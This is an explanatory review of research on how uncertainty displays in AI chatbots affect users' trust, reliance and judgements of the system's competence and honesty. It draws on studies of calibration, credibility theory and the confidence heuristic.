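# Showing an AI System's Uncertainty: Effects on Perceived Competence, Honesty and Trust

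## Uncertainty displays, trust and reliance: the basic ideas

An uncertainty display is anything in an AI system's interface, or in the wording of its answer, that shows the user how likely the system is to be wrong. Designers add these displays to chatbots, medical decision aids and other AI tools to help users decide which answers to rely on and which to check. Researchers in human–computer interaction study whether these displays help users do this. They also study how the displays affect the system's credibility (how believable it seems), which depends on how competent and honest users believe it is.

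Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure, and the chatbot answers "100 mg twice a day". Without changing the dose, the interface can show the answer alone, print "30% confident" or "low confidence" underneath, or open with a hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but". *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,151 American adults that included this question among others. The displays tested included a 30% figure and a low-confidence label. Some participants saw the right dose and others saw a wrong one, 500 mg.

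A warning can protect someone who saw the incorrect 500 mg answer, because it may prompt them to look up the dose. But the same warning also casts doubt on the correct answer of 100 mg, and a user who sees enough warnings on correct answers may give up on a system that is mostly right. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, describe how this could happen with a hypothetical tool for staging breast cancer. If its predictions had wide error bars, the bars for many healthy patients would include early-stage cancer, and doctors might override the tool every time.

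### Kinds of display

The displays that Warren and colleagues tested cover the answer as a whole: a percentage, a high or low label, the same label in a more prominent chat bubble, and a sentence in the answer itself, such as a remark that not all sources agree. But one answer can contain several claims, some more reliable than others, so Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared a single score for the whole response, drawn as a bar, with two finer displays. These were a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and red shading behind individual words, darker where the model was less certain. Wording and placement can change how people react, so results for one format may not apply to another.

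### Where a confidence figure comes from

Confidence here means the system's stated probability, or degree of sureness, that an answer is right. Developers can obtain this estimate in several ways.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing a probability for each possible next token. Developers can estimate a model's confidence from these probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, took the probabilities of the letters A to D, rescaled them to add up to one, and treated the chosen letter's share as the model's confidence. Developers can also estimate confidence from agreement, either by asking a model the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or by training several models and measuring how far they disagree. The easiest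 method is to prompt the model to write a percentage next to its answer.

Each method has a weakness. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human feedback. Repeated sampling requires running the model several times for every answer. A model's stated confidence is often too high, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that better prompts do not consistently fix this. It is also unsettled which method works best. Earlier comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities reached different conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) showed experimentally that the ranking can change with how the measurement is done, even when the answers stay the same.

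Uncertainty can come from the question or from the model. Bhatt and colleagues use the standard terms aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or unrecorded factors in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Questions about the blood pressure drug labetalol can involve both. Doctors adjust the dose to the patient's response, so more training could not give a model the right long-term dose for a patient it knows nothing about. More training data would help, however, if the model was unsure because it had met few texts about the drug. A single percentage combines the two kinds of uncertainty, although users need to respond to them differently. A user can add details about the patient to narrow the question, but consulting another source makes more sense if the model lacks knowledge of the drug.

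Users see only the figure, and they interpret it in conflicting ways. In eight interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between interpretations within the same interview.

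### Calibrated confidence

Confidence is calibrated when it matches results, so that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. To compute it, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

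ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. For example, a system marks 60 of its 100 answers "90% confident" and gets 45 of them right (75%). It marks the other 40 "30% confident" and gets 18 right (45%). Both bins are off by 15 points, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.15. The system is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the two errors don't cancel out because the formula uses absolute gaps.

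This system got 63 answers right out of 100. If it had printed "63% confident" under every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but the display wouldn't have helped users tell which answers were more likely to be right. The badly calibrated version is more useful because its high-confidence answers are right more often than the rest. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a system that always reports 0.6. They call the missing property discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones.

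Researchers often measure discrimination with AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. With ties counted as half, the constant "63%" display scores 0.5 and the two-bin display scores about 0.65. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, real confidence signals mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85. A display built on a signal in that range will put low confidence on many right answers. Some of those results come from models as old as GPT-4, so newer systems may do better.

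### Trust, reliance and reliability

A system's reliability is how often it is right. Trust and reliance both concern the user, and Lee and See distinguish them in *Trust in automation*, a review from the early 2000s. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts, checks or rejects an answer. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

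People can rely on an automated system too much (overreliance) or too little (underreliance). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overrelied on a faulty navigation system, letting it carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills underrelied on automated controllers, rejecting them and losing much of their potential benefit.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) turns these ideas into rates, counting only cases where the user's first decision differs from the AI's recommendation, because a user who already agreed with the AI has not relied on it. For example, a user might disagree with the AI in 40 cases, 25 where the AI is right and 15 where it is wrong. If the user switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 25 and 6 of the 15, the underreliance rate is 40% (10 of 25 right answers rejected) and the overreliance rate is also 40% (6 of 15 wrong answers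 accepted). The user's reliance is still selective, because they accept right answers more often (60%) than wrong ones (40%).

Suppose the system now displays its uncertainty, and the user switches in only 10 of the 25 cases where the system is right and 3 of the 15 where it is wrong. Overreliance has halved to 20%, but acceptance has dropped by 20 points for right and wrong answers alike, and the user is no better at telling them apart. This is trust erosion, a fall in trust or reliance that is as large for right answers as for wrong ones. If an experiment reports only overreliance, readers cannot distinguish trust erosion from a real improvement.

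Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to these rates because accepting a wrong answer is not always a bad decision. If a user's own guess is right 40% of the time and the AI is right 70% of the time, following the AI is the better choice, even though it will sometimes be wrong. They divide the user's losses into those from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and those from following it in the wrong cases. This distinction is useful for judging displays, since a warning can easily change how often people follow the AI without improving their choice of when to follow it.

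*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that questionnaire ratings of trust and confidence also do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the right answers. A user may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI.

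The "63% on everything" problem also applies to trust. Lee and See define calibration of trust as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and resolution of trust as how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right seven times in ten, and gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, has well-calibrated trust but no resolution, so they cannot tell which answers to check.

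Low resolution seems to be normal when a system displays no confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a GPT-4o model, all old by now, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People's estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60 for discrimination, barely above chance, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same kinds of question. The internal confidence therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations did not convey it. This gap is the best argument for displaying uncertainty.

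### Three comparisons

Whether a display makes users rely less on a system depends on what it is compared with, and studies often mix different comparisons. Suppose users accept 80% of answers with a high-confidence display, 50% of answers with a low-confidence display, and 70% of answers with no display, and the system shows high confidence on two-thirds of its answers.

| Comparison | Acceptance | Difference |
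|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence display against high-confidence display | 50% against 80% | −30 points |
| Low-confidence display against no display | 50% against 70% | −20 points |
| System that always displays confidence against one that never does | 70% against 70% | 0 |

Comparing low-confidence with high-confidence displays shows that users notice the display and respond to it. It does not show how much a developer loses by displaying uncertainty, because part of the 30-point difference is a gain from the high-confidence displays. Much of the published evidence comes from such comparisons. An early study by Zhang and colleagues, summarised in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), found that people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues found that participants rated the accuracy of answers slightly lower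 with a low-confidence display (3.62 out of 5) than with a high-confidence one (3.77).

How much a warning reduces reliance on an answer, compared with the same answer shown without one, depends on how people read the answer without the warning. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. They chose to rely on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and on plain ones, such as "The answer is", nearly as often. With hedged openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. If people read a plain answer as confident, adding a hedge reduces reliance almost as much as replacing "I'm certain" with "I'm not sure". These participants had little besides the wording to go on, so the effect is probably smaller when people can read the whole answer.

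The last row of the table is the relevant one for a developer choosing a policy for a whole product, where losses on some answers can offset gains on others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight hard medical questions, half of which the AI had answered wrongly. Participants who always saw a confidence score for the whole answer agreed with the AI 65.7% of the time, against 67.4% for those who never saw one. The difference was not statistically significant, but 48 people in each group may have been too few to detect a modest loss. Shading individual words raised agreement to 73.0%. Warren and colleagues' much larger experiment had a similar result, although each participant saw only one answer. With high and low displays pooled, no format differed significantly from answers shown alone in perceived accuracy.

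## How people judge a system's credibility, and where a display enters

Researchers studied why people believe or doubt computers long before AI chatbots appeared, and their theories help explain why the same warning can greatly reduce a system's credibility in one setting and leave it unchanged in another. Tseng and Fogg (1999), in *Credibility and Computing Technology*, treat credibility as a judgement the user makes, so two people can disagree about the same program's credibility. The judgement has two main parts. Expertise, or perceived competence, is how knowledgeable and skilled the system seems. Trustworthiness, or perceived honesty, is how truthful, unbiased and well-meaning it seems.

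Users judge a computer's credibility only when they think it could be incompetent or biased, so hardly anyone questions a pocket calculator. Tseng and Fogg list situations in which credibility matters, and uncertainty displays fall under one of them, when a computer reports on its own state. Another example is a laptop estimating how long its battery will last. If the battery dies early, the owner learns not to believe the laptop's reports about itself. If a chatbot prints "90% confident" under a drug dose, the user can find fault with both the dose and the estimate.

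### Four types of credibility and two errors

Tseng and Fogg also divide credibility by where it comes from. Presumed credibility rests on general assumptions, such as the belief that friends tell the truth and car salespeople may not. Reputed credibility comes from third parties, for instance through a prize or a magazine's product tests. In one experiment they cite, people found a technology labelled "specialist" more credible than one labelled "generalist", although only the label differed. Surface credibility comes from simple inspection, such as a glance at a page's design. Experienced credibility comes from first-hand use over time. Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, calls this type "earned" and gives the example of a site that has provided accurate information for a year.

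A new user has no record to go on, so an uncertainty display first affects surface credibility, along with the layout and tone of the answer. With use, it also affects experienced credibility, because the user finds out whether answers marked 90% hold up. Tseng and Fogg give the example of a spell-checker that loses credibility by repeatedly flagging correct words, until users decide it is not very good at spelling. A chatbot that puts low confidence on many right answers has a similar fault, but its users are less likely to discover it. A writer can see at once that a flagged word is correct. A patient who sees a low-confidence label on the right dose may never learn that the dose was right, and may go on thinking less of the chatbot.

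Lost credibility is hard to regain. The studies Tseng and Fogg reviewed found that a system can regain it by giving good information over a period of time, or by repeating the same error until users learn to allow for it. Both require people to keep using the system, and people who no longer believe a product usually stop using it.

Tseng and Fogg call it a gullibility error when a user believes a product that is not credible, and an incredulity error when a user disbelieves one that is. These errors correspond to overreliance and underreliance, but they concern belief, while reliance is behaviour. A user can believe a system's wrong answer about a drug dose and still never take the drug. Tseng and Fogg also apply the errors to a product as a whole, while researchers count overreliance answer by answer. If a chatbot gets nine out of ten answers right, someone who believes all ten has judged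 the product fairly well but has still accepted one wrong answer.

Tseng and Fogg thought that people are more prone to gullibility when they know little about a subject or have already failed at the task on their own. Experts judge a product more strictly and are more prone to incredulity. Schools and other institutions teach people to avoid gullibility, but no outside group works on incredulity, so Tseng and Fogg ask the people who design the products to reduce it without increasing gullibility. By that standard, trust erosion is no improvement, because it only replaces gullibility with incredulity.

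### Noticing and judging

Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (2003), explains how a single element of a web page affects the overall judgement. He based the theory on four years of studies at Stanford with more than 6,500 participants, though he called it preliminary. Two things must happen before an element can affect credibility. The user has to notice it, and then has to make a judgement about it. Fogg writes this as a product:

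impact on credibility = prominence × interpretation

Prominence is the likelihood that a user notices the element. Interpretation is the value the user gives it, good or bad. A user who notices a broken link, for example, may take it as a sign that the owner has neglected the site. Users repeat this with one element after another until they are satisfied with their conclusion or run out of time.

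Suppose people rate a chatbot's credibility from 1 to 5, and the interface shows "low confidence" in small grey type under an answer. If 20% of users notice the label and each takes off half a point, the average rating falls by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the developer moves the label to the top of the answer and 90% notice it, the average falls by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The second drop is larger because more people notice the label, though each still takes off half a point.

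Different reactions can produce the same average change in rating. The rating in the example would also fall by 0.1 if every user noticed the label and took off a tenth of a point. The developer would then have to change the label's wording to change the effect, whereas in the original example moving the label can change it a great deal. Reactions can also cancel out. If half of those who notice the label add half a point for candour and the other half subtract half a point for incompetence, the average stays the same however prominent the label is.

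The two factors are not always independent. Putting the label in a red box may make it both more noticeable and more alarming. If 90% of people notice the box and each lowers their rating by 0.8 points, the average rating falls by 0.72 points.

Fogg lists five influences on prominence: the user's involvement, the site's topic, the task, the user's experience, and individual differences such as literacy. He thinks involvement, meaning the motivation and ability to examine the content closely, may matter most. Interpretation depends on the user's assumptions, knowledge and circumstances. For example, someone hurrying to book a flight at work will probably resent every pop-up advertisement, but the same person planning a holiday at home may welcome a relevant one.

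Fogg used the theory to explain two puzzling results. In a 1999 experiment, typing errors on a web page damaged its credibility more when readers needed the information more. His explanation is that involved readers notice more of the errors. This fits the result, but readers with more at stake may instead notice the same errors and judge them more harshly. A researcher would have to measure what readers noticed, as well as how they rated the page, to tell the two explanations apart.

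Wathen and Burkell, quoted in *Information Triage*, expected involvement to have the opposite effect. They argued from theories of persuasion that a user with a high need for information "will overlook weak peripheral cues", and that surface features matter more in casual reading. *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online* (Metzger and Flanagin, 2015) reviews evidence that partly reconciles the two views. When information matters more to people, they use more cues and are less likely to rely on a site's looks alone. They may forgive an ugly page but still object to a typing error if they take it as a sign that nobody checked the facts. An uncertainty display is directly relevant to whether the answer is right, so involved users will probably notice it more and give it more weight.

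The other puzzle was about privacy policies. A survey in early 2002 suggested that a site's privacy policy was a key element of its credibility, but a study later that year found that such policies had almost no effect. Fogg points out that the survey asked people by telephone how much a policy would matter to them, which measured only interpretation. In the later study, people visited real websites and almost never noticed the policy.

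Experiments on uncertainty displays can go wrong in the same way. If researchers point participants to a confidence label and then ask for a rating, they learn how people interpret the label, but may greatly overestimate its effect on someone skimming an answer at work.

### What trust models add

Psychologists who study trust between people divide perceived honesty further. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995 that people trust someone based on ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See similarly divide the basis of trust in automation into performance, process and purpose. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

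| Tseng and Fogg | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Lee and See | The user's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Ability: skills in the relevant field | Performance: what the system does and how reliably | Does it get things right? |
| Trustworthiness | Integrity: keeping to principles the other person accepts | Process: how the system works and whether that suits the task | Does it work in a way I can accept? |
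| Trustworthiness | Benevolence: motives in line with the other person's | Purpose: why its designers built it | Whose interests does it serve? |

The last row is the hardest to apply to a machine. Lee and See note that automation has no intentions of its own, though its design reflects its makers' intentions. They add that as a system takes on human features such as speech, people may attribute motives to it. A user who suspects a chatbot of bluffing may therefore be blaming the company, the program or both.

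Users also draw conclusions about one aspect of a system from what they know about another. According to Lee and See, people who watch a system perform form ideas about how it works, and from those they form ideas about why its designers built it. A confidence figure is information about performance, but users may also take it as a sign that the developer is being open with them. Such conclusions can damage trust when experience contradicts them. Lee and See cite research on managers in which a mismatch between stated intentions and actions did particular harm to trust. A developer who advertises honest AI and then shows "95% confident" under wrong answers runs a similar risk.

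Bhatt and colleagues used Lee and See's three dimensions to speculate about how displays of uncertainty would affect trust. If a model's uncertainty seems too large or badly calibrated, users may think it less competent. If developers hide or misreport the uncertainty, users may think poorly of their intentions. If the uncertainty is impossible to understand or comes as a surprise, users may find the system unpredictable. Bhatt and colleagues reported no experiment to test these ideas, though other researchers have since run experiments on competence and honesty.

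According to the first two predictions, a developer who displays a large uncertainty may make the system look less competent, but one who hides it may make the company look less honest. Fogg's theory suggests that users will react to these choices at different times. They can see a low-confidence label immediately, but they will judge the company for hiding uncertainty only if they find out, perhaps after a confident answer turns out to be wrong. Any loss of perceived competence therefore appears early and is easy to measure in a short experiment, while any loss of perceived honesty may appear months later or never. A developer who looks only at early ratings will tend to favour hiding the uncertainty.

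The third prediction has some support from Warren and colleagues' interviews, in which participants interpreted percentages in conflicting ways. But people who misunderstand a figure do not necessarily distrust it, and one participant's misreading gave them a reason to check answers less.

### Careful and quick judgements

Bhatt and colleagues expected people to react to uncertainty in two ways. Some would examine a detailed probability and adjust their trust to it. Others would go by a quick impression, and might take the mere presence of a figure as a sign that the engineers were sincere or that something was wrong. Psychologists call the careful approach systematic or analytic processing, and the quick one heuristic processing because it relies on rules of thumb, or heuristics. In their theories, people use heuristics when they lack the motivation or the ability to examine the information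 closely.

Most people seem to use both routes. Metzger and Flanagin describe a survey of 3,991 American adults who reported double-checking facts and looking at other websites, but also trusting their gut feelings. Surveys of this kind probably overstate the checking. In other research that Metzger and Flanagin review, internet users said they verified information only "rarely" to "occasionally", and they preferred the methods that took the least effort. However, Metzger and Flanagin also point to growing evidence that quick judgements based on simple rules can work as well as more laborious ones in some decisions.

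*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies these ideas to AI. Liao and Sundar argue that users never observe a model's trustworthiness directly, so they rely on cues, which are any information in the system that contributes to a judgement of trust. Cues can come from the model's output, from information about how the model works, such as a confidence score, or from the way people interact with it. Users then either think carefully about a cue or apply a rule of thumb, and some rules of thumb are unreliable. Liao and Sundar describe a "numeric heuristic", by which people associate numerical explanations with an intelligent algorithm. If a confidence score triggers the same association, users could be impressed by the precision of "30% confident" even though it means the answer is probably wrong.

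A rule of thumb can also suit one user and mislead another. Vera Liao and Sundar discuss people's habit of thinking an AI more capable when it agrees with them. They consider this reasonable for experts in the task, whose own judgement is usually sound, but not for beginners. They also imagine a symptom-checking app used by patients with no medical training and by the patients' doctors. If the app displays high confidence in a diagnosis that matches a patient's own guess, the patient may be persuaded by both the confidence and the match, although the match is very weak evidence. A match with the doctor's own judgement is real evidence because the doctor has the training to assess the diagnosis.

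Vera Liao and Sundar call a cue "warranted" if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects a real property of the model, and it leads the intended users to trust the model about as much as it deserves. A developer may honestly report a confidence percentage that separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it fails the third condition if users read 70% as "safe to accept" or as "useless". Calibrating the system's confidence doesn't guarantee that it meets this condition, which depends on the people using it. Vera Liao and Sundar suggest testing the condition by changing the quality of the model and measuring whether people's trust changes with it.

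Users can't easily check whether a system is truthful, so Vera Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as certification by an established review board or a good record in audits. They borrow this idea from evolutionary theories of signalling, in which a signal is more reliable when those who lack the quality it indicates would find it too hard to send. By this measure, a printed percentage is weak evidence of honesty, because any developer can prompt a model to write one. An independent audit of the percentages would be more convincing, but Vera Liao and Sundar acknowledge that costly requirements could push out smaller companies.

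### Beliefs about machines

Presumed credibility matters for uncertainty displays because many people already have ideas about machines, such as that computers are exact and impartial. In the experiments Tseng and Fogg reviewed, people found computers no more credible than human experts, and in some studies less so. These results did not support the writers the two cite, who said the public saw in computers an "aura of objectivity" and "superior wisdom".

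Recent research suggests that such results are mixed partly because people hold opposing beliefs about machines. Researchers call the belief that machines are objective and accurate the positive machine heuristic, and the belief that they lack intuition and human judgement the negative one. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Mengqi Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 291 American adults fact-checks from either a human or an AI. People trusted the fact-checker more when the interface brought the positive belief to mind. But they also distrusted the AI for lacking human judgement, and according to Penn State's account of the study, the two beliefs offset each other. An experiment that compared only average trust in humans and machines could therefore miss both effects.

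Users' beliefs about machines could change how they interpret an uncertainty display. A user who expects a machine to be exact may take "I'm not sure" as a sign that it is faulty. Another, who thinks of machines as rigid, may find the same phrase reassuringly human. The first reaction would lower the chatbot's credibility, while the second would raise it and could weaken the warning that the answer may be wrong, because the chatbot seems more likeable.

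*Chat but Verify* (Mengqi Liao and Sundar, 2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. In this experiment, 477 people were told that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger treats cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants gave the information more credence when the style was highly conversational, even when it was blatantly wrong. Mengqi Liao and Sundar traced this to the negative machine heuristic, the tendency to think of a machine as mechanical and incapable of judgement. The conversational style made people less likely to think of the assistant this way, which increased their trust without having to persuade them that it was accurate.

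The experiment also varied the interface's warnings and checking tools. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which they either had to click before continuing or could ignore. A last group had neither icon nor button. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who could ignore the button clicked it.

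In Fogg's terms, the icon could have failed because people did not notice it or because they noticed it but thought it mattered little. The second explanation seems quite likely for a general warning that information may be incorrect, since it doesn't indicate whether a particular answer is wrong. A label that appeared only on doubtful answers might work better. The results for the optional button are also hard to interpret because people who chose to click it may have been more suspicious to begin with, a problem the compulsory button avoids.

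Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results cannot distinguish between people becoming more selective about which answers they rely on and people trusting the system less overall. A button that leads to real evidence should help people confirm true answers as well as detect false ones, which a warning icon cannot do, but the experiment did not test this.

### Where a chatbot differs from a website

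Fogg developed his theory for websites, and most of what he studied stays the same throughout a visit. A privacy policy applies to the whole site, and a reader who finds a typing error on one page may reasonably wonder about the others. Each element therefore adds to or subtracts from one overall judgement. *Persuasive Technology* divides that judgement using a grid that crosses the four types of credibility with a site's operator, content and design. But its entry for earned credibility and content, that the site's content "has always been accurate and unbiased", describes a long record rather than a single page. Metzger and Flanagin come closer to a chatbot user's situation when they observe that readers of Wikipedia can judge the site, one entry or an entry's authors, and that these judgements may conflict.

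A chatbot with an uncertainty display gives a new confidence figure with every answer, and its developer wants users to react to each figure separately. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for the degree to which a person's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what a system can do. When it is low, trust reflects only the system's average capability over the long term. Suppose two people each take off one point of credibility after seeing a low-confidence label. One takes it off that answer only, looks up the dose, and accepts the next answer, marked 90%, as readily as before. The other takes it off the chatbot and is just as suspicious of the next answer. Fogg's formula gives the same one-point loss for both.

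## Why high displayed uncertainty can make a system look incompetent

A low-confidence label describes one answer, but a user who sees it may start to doubt the chatbot's competence in general. That inference takes a few steps of reasoning, which most people probably make without noticing.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, and can't tell whether "100 mg twice a day" is right. The easiest evidence to find is how sure the chatbot seems. In their experience, people who understand a subject usually answer questions about it more confidently than people who don't, so "30% confident" suggests to them that the chatbot knows little about labetalol. They may then suspect that its other medical answers are poor too.

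This reasoning is sensible as far as it goes. Say the user thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and expects a skilled one to show low confidence on 20% of such questions and an unskilled one on 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the chatbot is skilled, given a low-confidence display, is:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

One label has halved the user's estimate, from 50% to 25%. But on a hard question, even a skilled chatbot would often be unsure. If a skilled chatbot would show low confidence 60% of the time and an unskilled one 80%, the same calculation gives 43%, a much smaller drop. The user can only make this allowance if they know the question is hard, and people who need to ask about a drug often don't. They may then blame the chatbot for uncertainty that comes from the question.

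Low confidence on an easy question should count against a system. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, one question was how fast a 2 kg block accelerates when a force of 4 N pushes it across a frictionless surface. In one low-confidence version, the chatbot added that there might be "disagreement in the math world" about the method. There is no such disagreement, and anyone who remembers Newton's second law could reasonably think less of the chatbot for suggesting it.

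### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists who study how people judge human advisers call this reasoning the confidence heuristic, the rule of thumb that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it by asking college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates that were reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave extreme estimates that were overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

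The later experiments showed that this was because students thought the more confident adviser knew more. In the third experiment, they also credited that adviser with more correct judgements. A judgement is correct here if it falls on the right side of 50%. If a stock rises, an adviser who gave it a 95% chance of rising and one who gave it a 60% chance were both correct, but people seem to remember the more confident one being right more often.

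Price and Stone also found signs that students who enjoy effortful thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly than other students did. This is surprising because, according to theories of quick and careful judgement, such people should rely less on rules of thumb. The finding suggests that encouraging users to think harder about a chatbot's answers would not necessarily stop them from treating confidence as a sign of knowledge.

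The moderate adviser's better calibration did not win it more support, which is an uncomfortable result for developers. If a developer lowers an overconfident model's displayed confidence to match its accuracy, the model becomes more like the moderate adviser. Users may then think it knows less, even though its answers are as good as before and its confidence figures are more accurate.

How much people use the heuristic probably depends on what other information they have. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) cites earlier work suggesting that the heuristic applies particularly when people can't communicate their evidence directly and listeners must infer its strength from how they speak. If a problem has a demonstrably right answer, someone who knows it can sometimes persuade others with a good argument and little show of confidence. But in one experiment the paper cites, confidence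 was the only one of five factors that predicted whether people used advice on this kind of problem.

A chatbot that works through a physics problem gives readers reasoning to check, but one that states a drug dose usually doesn't. A low-confidence label should therefore reduce the chatbot's perceived competence more when it accompanies the dose than when it accompanies the physics answer, at least among readers who can follow the physics.

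### When confident advisers make mistakes

Confidence is a risky way to gain credibility, because a confident adviser can lose more of it by being wrong. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed this in two experiments on witness testimony. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants judging two witnesses to a car accident at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

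The mistake was unrelated to the accident, but it mattered because it showed how reliable each witness's confidence was. A witness who is sure of one false detail may be just as sure of others, whereas a witness who was unsure of it had at least warned that it might be wrong. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people infer a source's calibration without being shown a calibration score.

A 2008 follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again used two opposing witnesses to a car accident and had participants choose between them. Neither the witnesses' confidence nor their accuracy alone could explain the choices. The researchers propose that people assume confidence is a valid sign of being right until they get evidence about how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. After that, they judge whether the person was justified in believing what they said.

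This limits the confidence heuristic to people who know little about a source's record. These include new chatbot users and regular users who never find out which answers were wrong. Participants in the witness experiments had a much easier task because someone told them plainly about the mistake.

Even when people have evidence about an adviser's calibration, they don't make full use of it, according to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (2026). Participants adjusted for advisers' general overconfidence, but much less than they should have, so they relied too much on overconfident advisers. They also gave too little weight to changes in an adviser's confidence from one judgement to the next, even though these were highly predictive.

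If people treat chatbots this way, they will react too strongly to a chatbot's general level of confidence and too weakly to the differences between its answers. Those differences are the useful part of an uncertainty display. Users would then give less weight to all of a cautious chatbot's answers, including the ones it marked as reliable, and would benefit less than they could from knowing which ones were doubtful.

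### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) tested whether people simply dislike uncertainty, as the research so far might suggest. It separated how sure an adviser seems from how much uncertainty the advice contains, which earlier studies had tended not to distinguish. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the outcome of a sports match, and made their own forecast. They then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

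Advisers who said they were "not sure" got worse ratings than confident ones, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But people did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. One exception, according to Chicago Booth's summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that people disliked it when an adviser who seemed confident qualified the advice with "probably". When people had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice than the one who gave certain advice.

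An adviser can be confident about something uncertain. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) give the example of someone whose best guess is that a stock will rise by 5%, and who is 95% sure that it will rise by between 1% and 9%. This person admits that the outcome is uncertain, but also seems to know a good deal about how stocks behave.

This is good evidence against the view that any admission of uncertainty makes a source look incompetent, but it may not apply to most chatbot displays. People know that nobody can be certain who will win a match, so a 60% forecast doesn't suggest that the forecaster is ignorant. But the usual starting dose of labetalol is in reference books, so if a chatbot is only 30% sure of it, the obvious explanation is that the chatbot doesn't know. Lohre (2020) suggests that whether people can admit uncertainty without losing credibility may depend on whether others attribute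 it to the adviser's lack of knowledge or to chance and other causes outside the adviser.

The form of the display also matters. Unlike "There is a 60% chance of rain," which describes the weather, "30% confident" describes the chatbot. Although it contains a number, it is closer in meaning to "I'm not sure" than to the probabilities in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments. A confidence figure below 50% also implies that the answer is probably wrong, which is odd to say when giving advice.

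A chatbot can give uncertain advice without seeming unsure. In the correct dose answer in Warren and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot gave a usual maintenance dose of 200–400 mg twice a day and explained that doctors adjust the dose to the patient's response. The range reflects real differences between patients, so it makes the answer look informed. But the wrong answer had the same form, with a range of 1,000–2,000 mg, which means a range can keep a system looking competent whether or not it is.

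### Applications that were right but unsure

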